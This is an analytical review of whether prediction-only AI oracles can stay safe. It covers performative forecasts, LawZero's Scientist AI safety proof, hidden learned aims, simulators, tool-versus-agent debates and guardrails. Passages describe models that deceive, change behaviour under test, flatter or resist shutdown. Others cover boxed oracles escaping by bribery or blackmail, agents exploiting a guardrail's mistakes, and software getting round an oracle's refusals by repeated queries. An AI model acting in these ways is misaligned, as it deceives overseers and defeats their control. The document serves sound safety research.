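A flood forecaster that overestimates the risk for every town changes what the towns build, whether it aims to get dams built or has just learned from faulty data. A pure predictor could come to influence events systematically in several ways. Its developers might select it for accuracy about events that its own forecasts affect. Training might produce an internal process with an aim of its own. Or the predictor might imitate human text so well that it writes what someone with a goal would write.

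### Forecasts that affect what they predict

A *performative prediction* changes the probability of what it predicts. Suppose depositors read a public forecast of the risk of a run on their bank. If the announced risk is below one half, most stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.10. If it is one half or more, many rush to withdraw and the probability is 0.99. Both 0.10 and 0.99 are accurate forecasts, because announcing either figure makes it the true probability.

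The usual measures of error still favour one of them. If a forecaster announces q and the event then has a probability of p, the expected squared error is

(q − p)<sup>2</sup> + p(1 − p)

The left term measures inaccuracy, which is zero for both forecasts. The right term measures how unpredictable the event is, and equals 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for the alarming one. Over 100 such banks, always giving the alarming forecast instead of the calm one would reduce the total squared error from 9 to about 1 and cause about 89 extra runs.

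Training a forecaster only on historical records doesn't reward it for causing bank runs. But a company might try out several forecasters on real banks and keep the most accurate one, which would probably be one whose forecasts cause runs. That forecaster could steer outcomes without wanting runs, looking ahead, or even representing the effect of its forecasts. Selection would favour its habit of predicting runs, much as natural selection favoured beavers' habit of plastering mud where they hear running water.

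In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) lists other ways a model could come to act on the incentive. For example, it might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or it might carry a habit learned from historical data into a setting where its forecasts have effects.

### When the best score goes to a bad forecast

Sometimes no forecast is accurate. In an example Hudson discusses, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. A forecast of 90 per cent is too high because it leads to extra care, and a forecast of 20 per cent is too low because it does not. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error, 0.13, is exactly 70 per cent, which is just low enough that the patient gets no extra care and has a 90 per cent risk of dying.

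A natural solution is to ask for *conditional forecasts*, one for each action people might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast that leads policymakers to introduce social distancing, which prevents the predicted infections. There may be no single forecast that is accurate, but a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it can be accurate in both cases. This works if the forecast affects infections only through the decision about distancing.

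A forecaster can still influence which action people choose, however. In the hospital, an honest forecaster would predict a risk of 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without. The hospital would then provide the care, and the forecaster's expected squared error would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster falsely predicted a risk of 95 per cent with extra care, the hospital would withhold it. Only the accurate forecast of 90 per cent would then be tested, and its expected error would be 0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that the standard scoring rules generally fail to reward honesty when forecasts affect outcomes, even if the forecasts are conditional.

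Hudson's remedy is to make two or more predictors compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Making the outcome more predictable helps them all equally, so none gains an advantage. If two predictors both forecast that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent, each scores zero. If one of them switches to its honest forecast of 20 per cent, and the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast for each option, the patient gets the care. The honest predictor's expected squared error is then 0.16 and the other's is 0.72, so the honest predictor can expect the higher score.

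Hudson proves that under such a scheme the decision-maker takes the action they would take if they knew the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive ones like this can achieve that result, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident. The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. The scheme also gives predictors less reason to be honest about actions the decision-maker doesn't take.

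Hudson also trained small networks to advise a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions, and deliberately let training reward the effects of forecasts on the decision. Without competition, the networks became better at predicting the result of whichever action the decision-maker chose, but worse at predicting the results of the actions overall. They had learned to push the decision-maker towards predictable options. Competition prevented this, and also reversed it in networks that had already learned to do it. The experiment shows that networks can learn to manipulate decisions when training rewards the effects of their forecasts, but not that they would learn this from training on historical records.

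Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring a forecast only by an estimate of its distance from the probability it brings about. For the bank, this means dropping p(1 − p) from the squared error, so that both accurate forecasts score zero. But a single outcome can't give an unbiased estimate of (q − p)<sup>2</sup>. Two independent outcomes y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub>, each recorded as 1 for a run and 0 for no run, can, because (q − y<sub>1</sub>)(q − y<sub>2</sub>) averages to (q − p)<sup>2</sup>. A bank rarely faces the same forecast twice in the same circumstances, though forecasters could perhaps use pairs of similar banks. Even a perfect estimate would leave the two accurate forecasts tied, and something else would still have to determine which one is announced.

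### Asking about every possible answer

LawZero's response is to keep the predictor from choosing what to tell depositors. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training it on *counterfactual questions* of the form "What would the probability of a run be if you announced q?", for different values of q. They would never ask it simply how likely a run is. An accurate predictor outputs 0.10 for every q below one half and 0.99 for every other q, which describes how depositors would react to each announcement.

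Separate software can then find the announcements that would come true. In the July 2026 version of the design, Bengio and colleagues require this software to choose between them by explicit, auditable criteria, such as a lower predicted risk of harm, so it would announce 0.10. If no announcement would come true, the software can choose the one that comes closest. But in Hudson's hospital that is again 70 per cent, the forecast that denies patients extra care, so closeness alone would be a dangerous criterion.

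Fornasiere and colleagues call answering these counterfactual questions accurately "an open problem". One difficulty is that historical records rarely show what would have happened to the same bank after a different forecast. Banks that received alarming forecasts were probably already weaker, so a predictor could easily overestimate how much harm the forecasts did. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Whether a predictor could generalise from these cases to a financial panic is an empirical question.

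*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) considers the simpler counterfactual question of how likely the event would be if the answer had no effect. Heitzig objects that the people who ask this question will read the answer, so the answer describes a world they don't live in. He also thinks an oracle's hidden preferences could influence which self-fulfilling answer it chooses. In his example, a start-up's chance of success could be 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of these figures the oracle announces to the founder and her investors.

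Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. The rule starts with the probability of the event if the oracle declines to answer. It then adds the probabilities that would result if people acted on any part of the set so far, and repeats this until the set stops growing. Some cases also require adding limits that the process approaches but never reaches. If silence would leave the risk of a bank run at 0.10, the rule stops there and the oracle reports only 0.10. But if depositors would take silence as a bad sign and run, the oracle reports only 0.99.

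The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but it doesn't protect the bank. Heitzig also describes a variant whose answer includes every self-fulfilling figure. For the bank, that answer would contain at least 0.10 and 0.99. Reporting both would be more informative but might itself start a run. LawZero's criteria could avoid the run, but only because someone has decided that runs are bad. That goal belongs to the people who wrote the criteria, just as the cost of a flood belonged to the reservoir operator.

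### An aim that training did not reward

Withholding feedback from outcomes removes one source of goals, but a predictor could still acquire a goal through learned optimisation, in which training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued that this could happen, and that the network's goal could differ from the one its developers trained it for.

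The worry about a pure predictor is that training checks only its outputs. Imagine two networks that predict floods equally well on historical data. One only predicts floods, while the other contains a process that aims to get dams built and predicts accurately during training because training would otherwise alter it. Their loss is the same, so it doesn't favor either one. After release, the second network could start to exaggerate the flood risk.

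The Sokoban network is evidence that part of this can happen, because its internal standard for a good move differed from its reward. But its developers rewarded it for solving puzzles, so it needed some way to pursue a goal. The base models that anticipate rhymes are closer to pure predictors, though they may only be predicting what a poet would write.

In a discussion on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, one participant distinguishes a system that pursues the same goal in every context from one that can pursue different goals, or none, depending on the context. The participant thinks a highly capable system must have the flexible kind of goal-directedness but not necessarily the fixed kind, which is more obviously dangerous. Another replies that the flexible kind is unstable.

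Training for prediction should help keep a network's aims flexible. To predict grandmasters, a network may need to work out how to win at chess, but its loss would rise if it also tried to win when predicting beginners. This pressure works only on aims that affect predictions during training, so it wouldn't correct the dam-building network, which predicts accurately until its release.

### LawZero's safety proof

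Bengio and colleagues try to show that such a network is very unlikely to emerge. Their proof concerns the predictor in LawZero's proposed Scientist AI. People specify a harmful event, such as the system's escape from human oversight. Before releasing an answer, software uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of that event, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the software withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this check in place, using it would raise the odds of harm beyond a set limit, according to the probabilities that the data actually support.

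The proof compares predictors that have similar losses. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply this fraction at any level of loss. Then, at every stage of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because the definition of C already limits what training can do. How reassuring the bound is depends on how small C and R are.

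The argument that R is small depends on coordination. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares this coordination to winning a game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, the probability of winning by random play is 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a mental-health chatbot whose replies the predictor checks. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the predictor to approve 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 errors in total. If one predictor in 100 made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They note that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

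The argument that C is small rests on consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Training then does not directly push the predictor towards dangerous answers. Bengio stresses that training must not reward anticipated effects either. Otherwise, training might favour a system that gave biased predictions because it expected them to lead engineers to provide it with more computing power, which would reduce its future errors.

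The case for safety also assumes that the harm would require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it doesn't cover a disaster that an ordinary mistake could cause. It assumes that neither the data nor the prior (the probabilities the system assigns before seeing any data) favours a harmful outcome. Finally, it assumes that an ideal predictor would be safe behind the same check. Checking answers one at a time doesn't establish this, because 1,000 answers that each raised the odds of harm by 1 per cent would together multiply the odds by about 21,000.

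### One aim behind many errors

Ten thousand coordinated errors are extremely improbable as separate accidents, but a predictor with a single harmful aim could work out which errors to make as it went along. Similarly, random moves almost never win a game of Go, but a Go program chooses all its moves by the same procedure, and it doesn't have to be proportionally longer to win a longer game. Suppose that, at some level of loss, one predictor in a million contained a process that aimed to harm the chatbot's users and could do so. R would then be at least one in a million, rather than 10<sup>−20,000</sup>, no matter how many errors the harm required.

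Bengio and colleagues reply that dangerous predictors should be rare because they require a very specific pattern of errors, whether those errors come from a hidden aim or from chance. They also require training to include a minimum share of questions about harm, so that errors on these questions increase the loss. The system's explanations also provide a safeguard, because a hidden aim would have to show up in them or lead to inconsistencies that training penalises. But they acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

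They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss. Suppose a plan depends on wrong answers to 10,000 of ten billion possible questions, all of which count equally in training. If each wrong answer added 5 to the loss on its question, the average loss would rise by only 0.000005. Asking more questions about harm would help, but a given plan might depend on only a tiny fraction of them.

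C is just as uncertain. To predict people well, a network has to model how they pursue their goals, so it may learn a general ability to plan. If a small further change could direct this ability towards a fixed aim, training might make dangerous predictors much more common without rewarding the aim. But the aim wouldn't make the predictions more accurate, and a network without it could be simpler.

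*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's criticism of a counting argument for the opposite conclusion, that future AI systems might scheme against people while pretending to share their aims. Both arguments count possible systems, and such a count is weak evidence of what training will produce unless we also know which systems training tends to find. LawZero's proof at least makes this dependence explicit by including C.

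Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice, and suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would show that R isn't small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small. Randomly initialised networks almost never predict well, so sampling them can't show how common dangerous predictors are among accurate networks, which matter most. The objection about a single aim makes figures like 10<sup>−20,000</sup> poor evidence that R is small, though it doesn't prove that R is large.

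### Simulators and their characters

A predictor with no aim of its own can still generate text in which characters pursue aims. The essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer Janus, distinguishes a language model, the *simulator*, from the characters it simulates. The laws of physics apply to both rocks and people with ambitions, but have no ambitions themselves. Similarly, a model can continue a letter as a doctor or a swindler would, without having either one's aims.

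*Janus Simulators* retells a story about a user who asked a model a question and got a stupid answer. When the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, the model gave a smart answer. The first time, it had produced a plausible continuation of the text, whether or not that was correct. A model can therefore give a worse answer than it could work out, without intending to deceive.

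According to a comment on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, Janus was looking for a word for "something that roleplays minus the implication that someone is behind the mask", and readers who conclude that a hidden creature must be playing all the characters misread Janus. If Janus is right, a threatening speech by a simulated villain isn't evidence that the model has a goal of threatening anyone. A better test of whether the model has its own goal is whether that goal keeps appearing when the characters change.

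The distinction shows where a goal comes from, but it doesn't limit the damage the goal can lead to. If a simulated hacker writes a working computer virus and someone runs it, the virus does as much harm as one written by a real hacker. Users are fairly safe while they treat the text as fiction or as a sample of what people might write. They lose that protection when they take a character's advice, or when software automatically carries out a character's instructions.

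A harmful character can also appear without anyone asking for one. Suppose the text so far has a 95 per cent chance of coming from an honest adviser and a 5 per cent chance of coming from a saboteur. An honest adviser would make a certain bad suggestion 1 per cent of the time, and a saboteur 50 per cent of the time. An accurate predictor gives the suggestion a probability of

(0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.0345

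If the software happens to pick it, the text contains a suggestion that saboteurs make far more often than other writers do. The probability that the writer is a saboteur rises to 0.025/0.0345, or about 72 per cent, so the model will probably continue as a saboteur would. Every prediction along the way is accurate, and the process uses no feedback from outcomes. Because the software keeps feeding the model's text back to it, one unlucky choice can lead to a long series of harmful suggestions that fit together.

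The Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this by estimating whether statements are true instead of continuing a conversation. It might still explain its data by positing a hidden malicious agent. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would make the system more cautious, because it would predict harm from the agent and withhold more answers. That is plausible if the system's answers match its actual predictions, which their safety proof is meant to support.

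### Predictors and models trained by reward

Much of the evidence that language models pursue unintended goals comes from assistants, which developers have also trained by reward. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models behaved deceptively, changed their behaviour when they recognised a test, or resisted being shut down before finishing a task. They attribute such behaviour partly to models imitating human drives and partly to training that rewards answers for their effect on evaluators.

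Flattery shows how a model trained on ratings differs from a pure predictor. If evaluators give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the trained model learns to agree because of the effect this has on people. A pure predictor would agree only as often as it expected the writer of the text to agree, so it would not flatter anyone when predicting a blunt critic.

*Foom & Doom 2* observes that language models generally seem nice, especially those from before developers started using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. If the later models behave worse, that would be a reason to blame the rewards rather than prediction, though newer models also differ in many other ways.

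Researchers could test this more directly by running the same shutdown test on a base model and on a version of it trained by reward. They could keep the task the same and vary the character, for example by describing the AI in the text as obedient, rebellious or indifferent. If the base model resisted shutdown only when the text described a rebellious AI, imitation would be the best explanation. If the rewarded version resisted shutdown in every role, it would be more likely to have acquired a goal from its rewards. Resistance by the base model in every role would be the most troubling result for LawZero, because rewards could not explain it.

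## Whether a world-modelling oracle stays a tool in use

A predictor with no goals of its own can still help people pursue theirs. The saboteur with the river model, for instance, needed only accurate flood forecasts. Whether an oracle remains a tool therefore depends partly on what its users ask and what software they build around it.

### From a model to a controller

A short loop turns a world model into a controller:

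1. Propose many possible actions, or sequences of actions.
2. Simulate each one with the model.
3. Score each predicted result by how well it meets a goal.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe what actually happened, and start again.

Engineers call this *model predictive control*. Zhu explains that planning again after every action helps correct for prediction errors. Only the scoring rule specifies the goal, so whoever writes that rule decides what the controller pursues.

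*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a Meta world model that controls a robot arm in this way. After learning from ordinary video, the system trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating an arm by remote control. The recordings had no rewards, and no labels for what the operators were trying to do or whether they succeeded. The network learned to predict a compressed description of the next video frame from what it had seen so far and how the arm moved.

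To give the arm a task, researchers show the system a photograph of the desired result. The software tries out 800 actions in the model, keeps the ones whose predicted results are closest to the photograph, and proposes 800 more that resemble them. After ten rounds, or about 8,000 simulated actions, the arm makes one move, which takes 16 seconds to choose. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm grasped a cup in 65 per cent of attempts. When the system was also shown photographs of two intermediate stages, the arm picked up a cup and put it somewhere else in 80 per cent of attempts.

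In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a larger family of models in a similar way, on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. With their largest model (8 billion parameters), a real arm grasped an object in 67 per cent of attempts, lifted one in 50 per cent and moved one to a new place in 27 per cent. The last figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80 per cent, because this time the planner had only a photograph of the final state.

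Models that predicted better also controlled better, although none had been trained to reach a goal. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations. On the real robot arm, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding. Improving a predictor of this kind therefore also improves the controllers that others can build from it.

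The whole loop is an agent in the thin sense, because it chooses movements for their predicted results. The network inside it is still a predictor, and with a different goal photograph, its predictions would be used to undo the work. Richens and colleagues proved that broadly competent agents contain a world model. The loop shows how little one has to add to a world model to make an agent, at least when the model can predict the effects of actions.

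Zhu describes two other routes. A program can learn by trial and error inside the simulation and then act without the model. A model that has no input for actions, like the weather model AIFS, is harder to use because its predictions don't include the actions that would bring them about. But a second network can learn to infer which action would produce a given change, and this can be used to turn a predicted future into instructions.

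### Asking which plan would work

An oracle that never acts can still do most of the loop if answering a question requires it to search. A driver who asks "How long does this route take?" needs only a prediction, but answering "Which route is fastest?" requires a search. If a journey has 20 junctions with two ways on from each, there are about a million routes, and the software has to compare them all or use a quicker method that gives as good an answer. The driver then only has to follow the directions.

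In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that powerful AI could be a tool and not an agent. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but, he held, has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts the argument, which was part of a long critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

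*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool describes the action and its likely results to a user, while the agent carries it out. On these definitions, a tool has simulated, evaluated and ranked the options before anyone reads its answer. Karnofsky also sketched the tool as a short program, and changing its last line from "report" to "do" would make it an agent.

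Human review can stop an AI's harmful plans, but it offers less protection when the plans are too long or technical to check. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, an AI looks for ways to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, killing all humans and curing all diseases. A person who sees both can reject the first. In his reply to Karnofsky on behalf of the institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. If nobody can confirm how the protein will fold, anyone who approves the plan has to take it on trust.

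Searching through many plans also makes an oracle's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose an oracle passes one harmful plan in 1,000 as harmless, and its errors are independent. Someone who submits ten harmful plans has about a 1 per cent chance of getting one approved, while software that submits 10,000 will get ten approved on average. V-JEPA 2's developers faced a mild version of this problem. They limited each simulated action to a movement of about 13 centimetres because the model's predictions were less reliable for larger movements, which were unlike those in its training data.

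### The dispute over tool AI

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle that has goals and must be kept in a box. Much of the earlier work on oracles was about the boxed kind. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that an AI that only answers questions may be safer than other types. The review adds that one can turn almost any AI into an oracle by restricting its contact with the world, which would leave its goals in place.

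*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) lists ways such an oracle might get out, including bribery, blackmail, pretended benevolence and answers whose subtle effects eventually lead to its release. In informal experiments, one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another to let it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. These dangers are much smaller if the oracle has no wish to escape. Bengio and colleagues contrast earlier plans to contain a finished superintelligence with their own proposal to train the system inside the box, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

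Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a design. A useful adviser needs a model of the world, a way to work out what the user wants, a way to search for plans and a way to explain the result, and each part can go wrong. For instance, if the program scores its answers by the outcomes they lead to, a false answer that leads to a good outcome can score higher than a true one. Consequence invariance is meant to rule out such scoring during training, but it doesn't specify what the user wants or make a complicated plan understandable.

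In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents even if the tools work. The first reason is economic. People want to reach their destination, and directions are only a substitute for that. A person who has to approve every step also limits how fast the system can go. Suppose someone takes four seconds to approve each move of a robot arm. If planning a move takes 16 seconds, approval takes up a fifth of the total time. If better hardware cuts planning to a tenth of a second, approval takes up about 98 per cent, and the owner has a strong reason to drop it.

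Human approval can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose between the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, sometimes errors as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data and experiments can learn more from less data. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it never does worse than a tool. This assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. In practice, the reward-trained language models that Li and colleagues tested were worse at predicting text than base models. Some of Gwern's examples of action, such as choosing which part of an image to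 process, happen entirely within a computation and give the system no influence over the world.

The point about data is harder to dismiss. Chu and colleagues observe that experience gathered by agents makes world models more accurate in the situations where decisions depend on them. But a predictor can benefit from experiments without choosing them itself. V-JEPA 2, for example, learned the effects of actions from a robot arm that people controlled.

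*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) questions the picture of superintelligence as a single mind pursuing its utility. Drexler notes that this picture began as an idealised model of human decision-makers, and proposes thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services instead. A service that translates documents or designs circuits can have a bounded task, however well it performs it. This is a good answer to the idea that great ability requires one agent with broad goals, but a weaker one to the economic argument, because a customer can buy a forecasting service and a robot-control service and connect them.

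Gwern and Drexler could both be right about different markets. Tools could last a long time where approval takes little time and mistakes do serious harm, as when a surgeon consults software before an operation. They are least likely to last where speed decides who wins, as in high-frequency trading.

### Planning under fixed objectives

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who proposed the architecture behind both robot models, would build the agent and control it through its objectives. According to *VJEPA* (2026), he wants autonomous agents to learn to predict the world at several levels of detail and over several timescales, and to plan with those predictions, without having to reproduce every observation or model rewards explicitly. Engineers would fix the objectives in advance, including limits on harm, and the system would choose actions it predicts will satisfy them.

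The advantage is that people can read the objective instead of inferring it from behaviour. But a fixed objective ignores whatever it doesn't measure. The robot planners score a plan by how closely the predicted scene matches a photograph. If the arm knocks a glass off the table outside the camera's view, the plan's score doesn't change. An objective that covered all serious harm would be much harder to write. Bengio and colleagues also need people to specify the harm their system should avoid, and they remark that a specification able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

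The objective also depends on the model's predictions. A rule against breaking glasses does nothing if the model wrongly predicts that the glass will survive, and a thorough search will tend to find such errors. Anyone who can edit the software can also change the objectives.

### LawZero's guardrail and its agent

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans to use its predictor first as a check on other companies' agents and later as the basis of an agent. As a *guardrail*, the predictor would screen another AI's proposed actions much as it screens its own answers, and software would block the risky ones. Bengio acknowledges that blocking an action is a decision, so even this use is slightly agentic. But the guardrail's only goal is to avoid dangerous actions, and he thinks society should decide how much risk to accept.

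Blocking can be dangerous. If the guardrail stops a medical system from raising an alarm, the patient may die. Bengio and colleagues note that their analysis assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option. They add that an agent would need some other safe action or policy to fall back on.

To build an agent, LawZero would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. This is essentially the loop that controls the robot arm. Bengio now presents this conversion as part of the plan, though Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, recalled that critics had once objected that an oracle would be too easy to turn into an agent this way.

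He worries that a clever agent could find the guardrail's mistakes. He proposes using one network as both agent and guardrail, and training it so that the agent doesn't exploit cases in which the guardrail is uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the system could reject questions on which it was unreliable. This should help with mistakes the network makes when its uncertainty is high, but confident errors would still get through.

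Bengio expects similar mathematics to cover the agent, but the safety proof he and his colleagues published in July 2026 covers only the predictor. They say their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes a safety case that also excludes larger agentic systems built on the predictor, and it describes agentic extensions as current research.

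Wiblin also raised doubts about cost and timing. A monitor as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing needed. Bengio broadly agreed, but thinks a guardrail could manage with less because predicting harm is a narrower task. However, the agent may outwit a much weaker monitor. An agent built on the predictor would need about as much computing as a leading company's model, which LawZero can't afford, having raised about $35 million from philanthropy at the time of the interview. It therefore plans to train small models from scratch and to adapt larger existing ones, although adapted models lose the mathematical guarantee.

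Companies might build dangerous agents before LawZero has anything to offer them. Wiblin described why some researchers prefer to improve current methods. If patching the worst problems cuts the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to 10, it achieves four times as much as any later method that removes the last 10 points. But if the patches cut the risk only to 40 per cent, removing the remaining 40 points would achieve more than the patches did. Bengio wants people to pursue both approaches, and would release the guardrail first because it could allow more time to develop the rest.

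### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call an oracle safe may mean that it has no goals of its own, that nobody can use it to do harm, or that nobody can easily turn it into an agent. A system can be safe in one of these ways but not the others.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses oracles that answer questions in only one domain, such as mathematics. A program that does algebra is hard to turn into an agent because it can't predict what an action would do. But a larger AI system might still exploit the program's flaws to manipulate the person using it.

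| System | No goals of its own | No harmful use | Hard to turn into an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed AI with hidden goals | No | No | No; it already is one |
| Computer algebra program | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| RoboJEPA's predictor | Probably | No; users choose the goal | No |
| Scientist AI with its guardrail, as designed | Very likely, if the proof's assumptions hold | Partly; it withholds answers that it expects to cause the specified harm | Only while its operators control access |

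LawZero's safety case addresses hidden goals but not deliberate misuse. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the AI, "fend for yourself". He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, so he wants international agreements as well as better designs.

Training alone can't make a rich world model hard to convert into an agent. To be useful as a guardrail, the Scientist AI has to predict what proposed actions would do, and a controller needs the same predictions to choose actions. Refusing to answer "Which plan would work?" would be only a small obstacle, because software could submit one plan after another and keep the one with the best predicted outcome.

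Operators can slow this down by limiting how many questions the oracle answers. At 100 questions a day, a search like V-JEPA 2's would need 80 days to choose a single movement, although a more efficient search would need fewer questions. Operators can also look for patterns of questions that suggest someone is running a search. These controls work only while the model stays on the operators' computers. Anyone can already run RoboJEPA without them, because Zholus and colleagues released all their trained models and the code for using them to control a robot.
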